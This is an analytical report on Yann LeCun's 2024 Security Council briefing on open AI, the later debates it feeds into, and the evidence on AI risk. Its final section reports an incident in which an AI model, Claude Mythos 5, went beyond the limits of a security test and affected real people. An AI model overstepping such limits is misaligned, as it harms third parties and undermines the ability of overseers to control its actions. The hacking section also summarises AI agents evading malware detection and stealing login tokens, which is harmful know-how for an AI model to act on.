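# Yann LeCun's Briefing to the UN Security Council on AI, December 2024

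## What happened at the Security Council on 19 December 2024?

On 19 December 2024, Yann LeCun briefed the United Nations Security Council on artificial intelligence (AI). LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, the company behind Facebook and Instagram, and a professor at New York University. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep neural networks, the technique on which today's AI is based. He was optimistic in his message to the Council. He saw no evidence that current AI endangered humanity's survival, and he expected future superintelligent machines to do what people told them. He wanted governments to help build free and open AI models that the whole world would train together.

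The Council is the UN body with primary responsibility for international peace and security. Five of its fifteen members are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. The presidency rotates monthly among the members. The United States held it in December 2024 and chose AI as the subject of one of its "signature events", which Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired.

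Before the meeting the United States circulated a concept note to steer the discussion. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a preview from a group that tracks the Council's work, lists four of its questions:

- How can the international community ensure that people develop and use AI responsibly?
- How can it govern AI in a way that helps peace and security and also narrows digital divides?
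- What more can states do to find and reduce AI's risks without creating a patchwork of rules that hampers innovation and keeps the benefits from developing countries?
- What more can they do to put safeguards around military AI?

The Council had held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. According to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic warned of misuse at that meeting, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned of human extinction.

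### The terms LeCun used

LeCun based his case on how companies build AI systems, which he described to the Council in two phases. First, a developer uses broad data to train a foundation model, a large model that others can adapt to many uses. Then someone fine-tunes it, or trains it further, for a particular task, language or set of values. Fine-tuning needs far less data and computing power, so a ministry or small company that could not build a foundation model can still fine-tune one.

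Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Some companies keep their weights on their own servers and sell access to the models. Meta let people download the weights of Llama, its family of large language models (the kind behind today's chatbots, which learn mainly by predicting text).

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Stricter definitions of "open source" also require disclosure about the training data and code, and a licence that doesn't restrict use. LeCun called Llama and similar models "open source", but people dispute whether Llama qualifies.

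An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many disasters don't meet that definition. For example, a cyberattack that shut down a country's hospitals would not be existential, though it would be a matter for the Security Council.

### The speech

The official verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024, S/PV.9821), shows LeCun speaking second, after Secretary-General António Guterres. LeCun began with AI's benefits, saying it would amplify human intelligence and that within a decade everyone would have a "virtual staff" of AI assistants, which they would talk to through smart glasses and phones. He said these assistants would make knowledge accessible in every language and speed up work on climate change and cancer. They would also raise productivity, which would help countries with ageing and shrinking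 populations.

He then turned to culture, where his policy argument starts. If people will eventually get nearly everything they read or watch through AI systems, the languages and values those systems carry matter a great deal. Foundation models would therefore have to learn from all the world's cultural material, in all languages, and the fine-tuned systems people use would have to be numerous and varied enough to represent every culture and value system. LeCun said this required foundation models to be free and open source, and training to be collaborative and distributed across data centres around the world. He did not explain the mechanics of distributed training to the Council, but it involves several sites training one model by exchanging weights or updates, while each site's data stays where it is.

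He then said that open-source foundation models would inevitably dominate, because software platforms that serve as infrastructure, such as the internet and mobile networks, always end up open source. He added that many governments find it unacceptable for a handful of companies to control their citizens' "digital diet". He cited Llama as proof that the open approach already worked, pointing to its 650 million downloads since mid-2023 and the 85,000 published models derived from it. Llama is a product of Meta, LeCun's employer, and the policy he wanted from governments would have suited the company.

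LeCun accepted that developers must test foundation models rigorously and "red-team" them, meaning deliberately attack them to find flaws. But he said that open platforms had historically been more secure than proprietary ones, and that predictions of a flood of AI-generated disinformation were clearly overblown. He then made the statement that has drawn the most attention: "There is no evidence that current forms of AI present any existential risk". He added that current AI was not even a significantly greater threat than search engines or textbooks. This second claim is much bolder, because it covers every kind of harm and not just the end of humanity. LeCun cited no studies for either claim.

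He then listed the shortcomings of current systems. They worked mainly with text, did not understand the real world and had no persistent memory. They could not really reason or plan, and they learned new skills more slowly than people or even animals. He presented these as current limits on AI's usefulness. These limits also seem to be part of why he found AI unthreatening, though he did not spell out the connection.

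LeCun said there was "no question" that AI would one day match and surpass human intellect, using systems very different from the current ones, able to understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan. These systems would carry out the tasks that people gave them, subject to guardrails, by which LeCun means constraints that a system's planned actions must satisfy. He compared them to laws that humans could not break. He did not explain how engineers would build such constraints or check that they held.

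LeCun's closing comparison was with the printing press, which he thought a better parallel than the industrial revolution. AI might bring a new renaissance by spreading knowledge, and it would contribute to peace through that spread of knowledge and through economic growth. He ended with two proposals for international cooperation:

- Countries should collect cultural material, provide AI supercomputers in several regions of the world, and agree on a method for the distributed training of one free and open universal model.
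- They should unify their regulation so that it does not hinder the development and release of open-source models.

LeCun's first proposal addresses the concept note's question about digital divides, and his second answers its question about a patchwork of rules almost directly. He did not discuss military AI or mention weapons, armies or war, a striking omission in an address to the Security Council.

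### Where the records differ

One sentence of LeCun's speech exists in two versions, which amount to different predictions. In the official English record, he says that AI with human-level abilities will not happen tomorrow, and a new sentence then begins: "Probably over the next decade or two, such superintelligence systems will do our bidding". Taken literally, this means that the systems will probably obey people over the next ten or twenty years.

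The United Nations also publishes an automatic transcript made by speech-recognition software. In it, "Probably over the next decade or two" is a separate fragment after the remark about tomorrow, and LeCun then says in a new sentence, without qualification, that the superintelligent systems will do our bidding. Two other transcripts join the fragment to the remark about tomorrow with a comma. They are Digital Watch's *9821st meeting* (2024), from the Geneva-based DiploFoundation, and *By amplifying human intelligence*, which the blogger svgn posted with the video of the speech. On this reading, the decade or two is LeCun's guess at when such systems will arrive, and his promise of control has no "probably" and no end date.

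The second reading is very likely the right one. Three transcripts favour it, but they are weaker evidence than they seem, because the readings differ only in where LeCun paused and the transcribers had to guess the punctuation. The sense of the passage is better evidence. After "It will not happen tomorrow", one expects to hear when it will happen, and LeCun had no obvious reason to limit his assurance to twenty years. The Arabic version of the official record, the UN Security Council's *الجلسة 9821* (2024), agrees with the English one, but it is a translation of the same text and so hardly independent evidence. The English record is marked provisional and invites corrections on its cover page, and it probably puts the date in the wrong place.

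The UN press release on the meeting, *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*, presents LeCun's "no evidence" remark as a comment on AI-generated disinformation. Disinformation was the subject of his previous sentence, but the remark was about current AI as a whole, so a reader of the press release would think he had dismissed a much narrower worry than he did. The press release also includes his forecast that AI would surpass human intellect but omits his assurance that it would stay under control, which makes him sound more alarming than he was.

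### How the Council responded

Guterres had already spoken at length about military AI, which LeCun left out. He said that recent conflicts had become testing grounds for it and that algorithms had reportedly been used in making life-and-death decisions. He insisted that humans must always keep control over such decisions and called the integration of AI with nuclear weapons particularly alarming. He repeated his call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, and asked for new prohibitions and restrictions by 2026.

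All fifteen Council members then raised military AI in some form. Blinken said that nearly sixty governments had committed to guidelines for their armed forces, and that Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed in November that only humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. France's delegate said that the decision to use force must remain a human responsibility. Slovenia's representative pointed to reports that AI was helping to choose targets in densely populated parts of Gaza, and said the risks were therefore neither speculative nor distant. Algeria and Ecuador wanted binding rules, while Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, thought it premature to discuss standards of responsible behaviour for weapons that use AI.

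Nobody challenged LeCun by name on the dangers of AI, but several speakers saw them differently. South Korea's ambassador warned that future threats could come from AI "being out of human control" as well as from people abusing it, which is hard to reconcile with LeCun's forecast of obedient superintelligence. Slovenia's representative described AI as both the greatest opportunity and an existential threat, and attributed this view to Guterres, who had not put it that way in his speech that morning. Neither speaker offered evidence, and South Korea's point was about the future, so LeCun's claim about current systems went largely untested at the meeting.

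Disagreement was most visible on disinformation. LeCun had just called the predictions overblown, but most members went on to list disinformation or the manipulation of opinion among AI's harms. Sierra Leone's delegate thought that parts of Africa were especially exposed. The other outside expert, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, spoke by video link and took a more careful position than either side. She named disinformation, algorithmic bias and the misuse of autonomous systems as risks that researchers had identified, and said that much remained to be understood about their scale. Her position seems the easiest to defend, given how little evidence anyone presented that day.

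Li, like LeCun, objected to the concentration of AI. She said a few very large corporations and select nations held much of the innovation, and she blamed the huge amounts of computing power and data that training requires. She proposed public funding as a remedy, asking governments for a "moonshot mentality". She wanted to extend worldwide a US pilot programme that gives researchers access to computing resources and government data. She also proposed a multilateral AI research institute, a network of research hubs that would pool countries' resources and set global norms.

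China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that AI was not a cake for a small group to divide and that a handful of countries should not decide how it is governed. He objected to "small enclaves with high walls", presumably a reference to US technology restrictions. Algeria's ambassador said the gap between rich and poor countries in AI was a question of "sovereignty itself". Nebenzia called home-grown AI a key condition of any country's technological sovereignty and wanted algorithms to respect the culture and traditions of each civilisation.

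This ought to have been a receptive audience for a free model that speaks every language. Yet the words "open source" appear in the record only in LeCun's own statement. The members who worried about access had other remedies in mind:

- Guyana and Sierra Leone supported a global AI fund, an idea from the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI.
- Mozambique, Malta, Russia and Sierra Leone spoke of transferring technology to developing countries.
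- The United Kingdom pointed to the £58 million it had given for AI research in six African countries.

Guyana's delegate came closest to taking up LeCun's ideas, asking the Council in general terms to consider how to advance recommendations, including those proposed at the meeting. The delegates' silence on his ideas is weak evidence of disagreement, since Council members usually read out prepared statements. The common resource LeCun offered, which everyone would help to build, also differed somewhat from the national capability that Russia and Algeria were asking for.

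His request on regulation did no better. France and Japan wanted to keep national rules from diverging, but their aim was a coherent system of governance, and neither mentioned protecting open models. Members argued more over who should write the rules. Blinken wanted the Council to help "set, update and eventually enforce international norms" on AI. Nebenzia replied that AI was a global issue and the Council was the wrong place for it, and he accused the United States of imposing rules on others while exempting itself. His position was consistent with Russia's earlier vote on military AI. Security Council Report noted that in October Russia had cast one of only two votes against a resolution on the subject in the General Assembly's First Committee, which 165 states supported. China preferred the UN as the main channel for governing AI. Switzerland and Slovenia both saw a role for the Council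 alongside the UN's other forums.

The Council adopted only its agenda that morning. It issued no resolution or statement, and briefings don't usually produce one. UN coverage put the Secretary-General first. *Humanity’s fate can’t be left to algorithms, UN chief tells Security Council* (Mishra, 2024), published by the UN's news service, UN News, led with Guterres's warning that delay in setting international guardrails would raise the risks. The press release placed LeCun third, after Li. The blogger svgn discussed the speech alongside *The Animatrix*, an animated film in which the UN turns away a nation of intelligent machines. He read the film as a warning about unchecked AI and human hubris, but called LeCun's view balanced and thought the path LeCun outlined could help avoid such an outcome.

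The Council returned to AI in September 2025 with a high-level debate. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) listed Bengio among the briefers. According to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*, Bengio told the members that scientists still did not know how to guarantee that AI systems would act safely. LeCun returned to the UN in June 2026, after leaving Meta, and argued for open-source AI again. In the United Nations transcript of that speech, he recalls his message to the Security Council and says it "didn't go very far back then". He says he also tried to persuade Meta's leadership, but that didn't work either.

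## Is his case for open models, trained jointly by many countries, sound?

LeCun asked governments to support AI models that anyone can download and adapt, and a single model that the whole world would train together. Events since the speech have strengthened the case for open models. Joint training is an early experiment with mixed results. His forecast that open models would inevitably dominate looks too strong.

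### The argument in outline

He gave the Council a short version of the argument, and in June 2026 he gave a fuller one at UN Open Source Week, according to the United Nations transcript. It has five steps:

1. AI assistants will supply nearly all the information that people see.
2. Every AI system has biases, so a handful of companies shouldn't control the assistants that everyone uses.
3. People need a wide choice of assistants for the same reason that they need a varied press.
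4. Most countries can't build a top model alone, so they need one with open weights that they can fine-tune.
5. That model must learn from every culture's material, and joint training lets countries contribute theirs without giving it away.

The first step in his argument is a forecast, but it only needs to be partly right. If AI supplied even a third of what people read and watched, it would matter a lot who controlled that AI.

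Decent evidence supports the fifth step. Speakers at an event described in the AI Alliance's *The week AI sovereignty became an engineering discipline* said that about 5% of people speak English as a first language, but that English makes up about 40 to 50% of the web text models learn from. The same article cites research by Durmus and colleagues, who found that language models lean towards US and European opinions and that translating the question doesn't fully correct this. The AI Alliance promotes open AI and LeCun advises it, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

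The second step is too narrow because it covers only companies. A government that fine-tuned the one assistant its citizens used could also exclude minorities and critics. Shaastra, an Indian science magazine, quotes a speaker of a small language who fears that Hindi and Santhali will erase it because young people find those languages easier to use digitally. A national model might make that worse. Open weights offer some protection, since a minority with enough money and skill could build its own version without the government's permission.

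The fourth step also has a gap. A company can keep its weights private and still let customers fine-tune its models on its own servers, so diversity doesn't strictly require openness. LeCun's best reply is that such customers depend on the continued goodwill of the company and its government, as events in June 2026 demonstrated.

### The June 2026 suspension

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To ensure compliance, the company disabled both models for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around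 Fable's safeguards, and it thought the method too minor to justify a recall. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, called this the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to customers worldwide the next day. The controls had lasted 18 days, according to *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (Axios, 2026). Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI.

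The episode is the best evidence so far for LeCun's worry about dependence. A foreign ministry that had built its services on Fable would have lost them overnight, but it would have kept any open-weight model it had downloaded. This also alarms people who fear misuse, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once others have downloaded it.

The suspension only partly supports LeCun's argument, though. A government can still stop a company from publishing its next model, so open weights protect a country's access to the models it already has, but not to future ones. The suspension was also short, and Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. Most importantly, a country can protect itself against another suspension by downloading any good open-weight model, without helping to train one.

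### Will open models inevitably dominate?

LeCun bases his forecast on a comparison with the internet. In the late 1990s, he told the June audience, anyone who wanted to start a website had to buy proprietary machines and operating systems from companies such as Sun Microsystems. Within a few years, cheap standard hardware and open-source software such as Linux had replaced them. The software in mobile phone towers made the same shift. He expects the market to push AI toward open platforms because they cost less, are easier to move between machines and can run locally, which protects privacy. He also thinks they are more secure, which is disputed.

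One weakness of the comparison with Linux is money. Volunteers can improve Linux on ordinary computers, but training a leading foundation model takes a huge amount of computing power, which somebody has to pay for before anyone can use the result. Public money may cover part of this. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes pretraining at a scale of about a trillion weights on shared European public machines, which had previously looked unfeasible. But a laboratory needs much more than one large training run to keep up year after year.

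The second weakness is that a model is harder to improve jointly than software such as Linux. A programmer can fix a faulty line in Linux and send the fix to the maintainers, who can read it and add it for everyone. Nobody can fix a model's weights this way, because each weight affects many behaviours and none has a readable meaning on its own. People can fine-tune an open-weight model, but this usually produces a separate model and leaves the original unchanged, so thousands of fine-tuned models may add little to the original they are all based on.

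#### What the Llama figures show

The 650 million downloads and 85,000 derived models that LeCun cited to the Council are Meta's own figures, published that same month. One company's servers may download the same model many times, so the number of users was probably far smaller than the number of downloads. The count of derived models covers those published on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and includes experiments that hardly anyone used. The figures show that a great many developers wanted a free model they could alter, but they don't show whether open models were beating closed ones.

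The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also objects to Meta calling Llama open source. An open-source licence must let anyone use the software for any purpose. Llama's licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission, and Meta's use policy ruled out certain purposes. Llama also didn't meet the Initiative's October 2024 definition of open-source AI, which requires developers to publish their training code and enough detail about their data for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system.

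The licence terms would rarely matter to a ministry that wants a chatbot in its own language. The missing information about training data matters more to LeCun's argument, because without it outsiders can't check whether a model has learned from their culture's material.

#### Meta changes course

Meta later showed how much an open model can depend on one company's strategy. After LeCun left, it did not release the weights of its new main models, the Muse Spark family. In August 2026 it released a small open model, Muse Glimmer, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in favour of open source, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). A few weeks later Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would release the weights, according to Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer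 to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

On 15 October, Meta released Muse Spark Open, which anyone can download. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the model has 816 billion weights and can run on two high-end desktop computers. This is good evidence for LeCun's claim that people will be able to run strong models locally. But the release came with conditions, as Chen reported in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (2026). The AI researcher Nathan Lambert listed them in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026): products must display "Built with Muse", companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate licence to deploy the model, and a use policy applies. Lambert called the model "extremely not open-source" by the standards of open-source software. Days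 earlier, Meta had launched its strongest models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and kept them closed.

Meta now gives away good models and sells its best ones. That is more open than its policy in the spring, but far from the free universal platform LeCun described to the Council.

#### The Chinese lead, and the gap to the best closed models

The strongest open-weight models now come from China. Lambert wrote in October that without Muse Spark Open and a model from the US company Reflection, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. The leading Chinese models still trail the best closed ones, by an amount that depends on the test:

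- Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months on its overall index between January and May 2026.
- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on 3 December, and the best US one, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind.
- In cyber capabilities the lag was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.
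- *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

The private tests are probably the better guide to ability, since developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident. Open models seem to be between three and ten months behind.

For many customers that is close enough. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) reported that Fireworks, which runs open models for other companies, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, twice what OpenAI's service for developers had handled in late March. The comparison slightly favors open models, because the OpenAI figure is several months older and leaves out ChatGPT. Still, in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, Williams (2026) thought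 the US bet on frontier models could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative.

Open models have thus done much better than a sceptic might have expected in 2024, but "inevitably" is still too strong. Closed models lead in ability, and the companies that publish weights can stop when it no longer suits them. LeCun's own example of mobile phones suggests that open and closed models are more likely to coexist. He told the June audience that their phones probably ran an open-source operating system, "unless you have an iPhone". The iPhone is a large exception, and open and closed systems have shared the phone market for well over a decade.

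Even if open-weight models replaced all closed ones, LeCun might not get what he wants. If everyone used Chinese and American models, a few companies would still choose the training data. He acknowledges this on the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* page, where he says "Most of the world downloads the result" and "Almost no one shapes the process." He proposes joint training to solve this problem.

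### How several countries can train one model

The basic method is called federated learning, and the AI Alliance credits McMahan and colleagues with formalising it in 2017. It works in rounds:

1. A coordinator sends the same starting weights to every site.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for a while, which changes the weights.
3. The sites send back their new weights, or just the changes, and keep their data.
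4. The coordinator merges the results, usually with an average in which sites with more data count for more.
5. The coordinator sends out the merged model, and the next round begins.

Suppose that two sites hold amounts of data n₁ and n₂, and that after a round of training the same weight has the value w₁ at one site and w₂ at the other. Then:

merged value = (n₁ × w₁ + n₂ × w₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

If the first site has three times as much data as the second, and their values for a weight are 0.8 and 0.4, the merged value is (3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.4) / 4 = 0.7. The coordinator does the same for each of the model's billions of weights.

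In this example the merged value is much closer to the larger site's. If that site trained on English and the other on Khmer, the shared model would favour English, which is the problem LeCun wants to solve. Equal shares would give a merged value of 0.6, but a site with a few thousand poor documents would then count as much as a national library. Someone has to set the shares, and countries could easily disagree about them.

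Joint training also has technical difficulties. The sites' models diverge between merges, and the average of two good models can be worse than either. Frequent merging limits the divergence but sends far more data over the network. Keeping data at each site doesn't fully protect privacy, because a model can memorise parts of its training data, and sharing its weights can then reveal them. Engineers can reduce this risk by limiting how much any single example affects the model, but that usually makes the model somewhat worse.

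### Project Tapestry

The AI Alliance (2026), a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched Project Tapestry on 8 April 2026 to put this idea into practice, with LeCun as chief science advisor. About 30 researchers and partners planned the work in Paris in May. According to the Alliance's *Project Tapestry Workshop Report*, each partner will train a shared model on its own data and return the changes for review. Each partner can also build its own version and keep full control of it.

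The design borrows from open-source software. Maintainers would review each contribution, record it and remove it later if necessary. This partly answers the objection that nobody can improve weights piece by piece. But maintainers can't read a change to the weights the way they read code, so they have to test the resulting model.

The first trial, Milestone Zero, finished on 1 September 2026. Four sites took part: BharatGen, an Indian public AI programme; Monash University in Australia; and sites in Sydney and Virginia. They trained and tuned shared models by exchanging weights, and no training data moved. The project's summary of the results leaves out the size of the models. They were probably small, since its roadmap plans even a "small model from scratch" only for the end of 2026. The trial produced four main findings:

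- With the total amount of training held constant, halving the number of merges left the result about a third worse.
- The Indian site had more computing and network capacity than the Australian one. It finished its data first and merged only a couple of the other site's updates.
- When one site dropped off the network, the others carried on training with the latest update they had.
- Further training on culturally grounded data changed how a model answered surveys about values, but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use.

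The first two findings raise a problem for a worldwide project. The countries LeCun most wants to include have slow connections and few chips, so they would find it hardest to merge often or keep pace with the rest. They might end up with a model that had learned little from them.

The fourth bears on his whole argument, because he expects fine-tuning to give each culture an assistant that reflects its values. If cultural training changes only the answers to survey questions, a hundred national assistants could differ in those answers but behave much the same. LeCun could reasonably reply that the trial adapted models late in their training, whereas he wants cultural material in the foundation model from the start. Nobody has yet shown that including it from the start works better.

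Milestone One was due to run from September to November, with more sites and another attempt at cultural alignment. The AI Alliance had posted no results from this milestone on its blog by the end of November. The roadmap schedules a frontier-scale effort for summer 2027 or later, if the project can get the computing power, data and money.

This timetable is a problem by the project's own standard. The workshop report says that there is "no meaningful sovereignty without frontier performance", because people will use the best system available. LeCun told the June audience the same thing. A country that wants a capable open model today can download a Chinese one that is a few months behind the frontier. To compete, Tapestry would need data that other developers can't get, such as national archives and recordings in languages with few speakers. There may be plenty of it. Researchers whom the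 AI Alliance cites expect developers to use up the public stock of human text between about 2026 and 2032, while much of what governments and companies hold has never been used for training. It is unknown how much of that data would improve a model.

### Unified regulation and the UN

LeCun put his second proposal, for unified regulation that doesn't hinder open models, more sharply in June, when he compared limits on access to AI with limits on the printing press and called them "medieval obscurantism". The strength of this argument depends on how dangerous the models are, since a tool for breaking into hospital computers would call for different rules than a textbook.

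Governments have moved only partly in his direction, and their rules are far from unified. The EU's AI Act gives open-source models lighter duties, but Constantin points out that the exemption does not cover frontier models, so the powerful universal model LeCun wants would probably not qualify. In the United States, Zuckerberg was still asking for lower barriers to open models in August 2026, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). Axios described the US approach that summer as ad hoc.

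The UN has agreed to discuss his ideas. The General Assembly resolution that set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, scheduled for Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, listed open AI models and the compatibility of national approaches among its topics. But the Dialogue has no power to unify national laws. Amandeep Gill, the UN under-secretary-general who opened the June event, described the Dialogue beforehand as "not a top-down process" and said its purpose was to help countries learn from one another. Gill supported open source but added that "Access is not the same as capability", because countries also need skills and computing power. Several Council members had said much the same in 2024, and free model weights alone don't provide those skills or that computing power.

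LeCun said that his message in the briefing "didn't go very far", which is fair as far as governments are concerned. He said in June that he had been promoting joint training for almost three years, so he had the idea well before he took it to the Council. He did not say why Meta's leadership had declined to take part. Meta was spending heavily on its own models at the time and may have seen little benefit in sharing control of one.

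LeCun has since changed the plan to depend less on governments. Anyone can sign up for Tapestry, and participants supply their own machines, though he still hopes that governments will encourage their universities and companies to join. He told the June audience that the Paris workshop had drawn people from several EU countries, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, the United Arab Emirates, India, Kazakhstan, Vietnam, Japan and Korea. Nvidia, AMD and Intel, which could sell chips to every new site, also came. BharatGen's public funding and use of India's national computing facilities come closest to the state backing he asked for at the Council.

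## Was he right about the dangers and limits of current AI?

LeCun wants anyone to be able to download a strong AI model, which makes sense only if such models are safe to release. Four of his claims to the Council bear on this. In December 2024, he had good reason to dismiss the risk that current AI would cause human extinction or a flood of disinformation. His comparison of AI with search engines and textbooks no longer holds, mainly because of AI's current hacking abilities. His claim that open platforms are more secure applies better to software than to AI models, and his claim that AI couldn't really reason was already doubtful when he made it.

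### Is AI no more dangerous than a search engine?

LeCun said there was no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk, or even a significantly greater threat than search engines and textbooks. The second claim depends on how much AI adds to what people could already do, which researchers call "uplift". If a library book explains how to pick a lock as well as a chatbot does, the chatbot adds little danger. Researchers usually measure uplift by comparing a group that has only the internet with a group that also has AI.

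The little evidence available in December 2024 supported him. Researchers at RAND, a US think tank, had found that teams planning a mock biological attack did no better with a language model than with the internet alone. The first International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired, came out a month after the speech and described a broad consensus that existing AI could not escape human control. But few people had run such tests, and the evidence soon became less reassuring. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it took the precaution of activating stronger safeguards against the model helping users with weapons.

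#### Biology

The best test of LeCun's comparison is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube, which is almost exactly LeCun's baseline. The other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters.

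AI made no significant difference to the main result, which was how many people completed the core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (69% against 55%) and tended to get further through each procedure. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.6. The trial makes a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely, but it doesn't show whether there was a modest one, and newer models are much stronger.

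AI made far more difference when the work was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The study had only 57 novices, but its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is just a faster way to look things up. The answers may have been somewhere on the internet, but most novices without AI couldn't find them or put them together.

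LeCun replied in June 2026, according to the United Nations transcript, that a recipe for a biological weapon is relatively easy to get but that building the weapon is "incredibly complicated". The laboratory trial supports him on this. But lack of knowledge is one of the obstacles, and AI companies no longer feel able to rule out that their models remove it. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, Anthropic treats the model as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons, though not new ones. It judged that the model's weaknesses still limited its ability to replace scarce human experts.

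There is little evidence that people have tried to build biological weapons with AI's help. Anthropic reported in September that it had blocked several pieces of research that could have helped someone develop one. One was a request for help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*). The company couldn't tell whether the research was legitimate, according to Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

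#### Hacking

The comparison with search engines fails most clearly in computer security. On 1 December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network had no deliberately planted way in, so the models had to find their own. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never took over the network. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

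The conditions favoured the models because the institute had switched off their safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave them a head start. A real company with alert defenders would be harder to break into, but a search engine can't break into a network at all.

Criminals and spies already use weaker models this way. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported Anthropic's finding that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 targets. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how such methods spread over the following months. A Russian-speaking espionage group had AI agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it whenever it was detected. A criminal group stole login tokens from more than 40 organisations' accounts in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic thinks lone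 operators can now run campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

LeCun distrusts such reports. After the November 2025 case, he told a worried US senator that people who wanted to regulate open-source models out of existence were manipulating him. At the VivaTech conference in 2026, he accused companies like Anthropic of lobbying to make open source illegal, according to the French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in the rules for open models, so some suspicion is reasonable. That objection doesn't apply to the AI Security Institute, which sells no models and got its result from a different company's AI.

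In the United Nations transcript he also replies that defenders can use the same AI to find and fix their own weaknesses, and that they are "certainly" better and more numerous than attackers. This may prove right for large technology companies, but it is less convincing for a hospital with old software and two technicians, because finding a flaw is much quicker than repairing it everywhere. His other reply was that breaking into a system is a long way from bringing down an electrical grid. That is true, and none of the known cases came near to threatening humanity. This counts against the fear of extinction, but it doesn't support his comparison with textbooks.

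LeCun spoke in 2024 about "current forms" of AI, so a model from 2026 isn't evidence that he was wrong then. But he repeated the comparison with textbooks and libraries in June 2026, and by then another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had taken over one of the institute's smaller simulated networks.

#### AI that acts against its makers' wishes

An AI system might also do serious harm that nobody asked for. Researchers call a system misaligned if it pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Real incidents have occurred, though none was a catastrophe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes one in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of a security test and affected real people and organisations.

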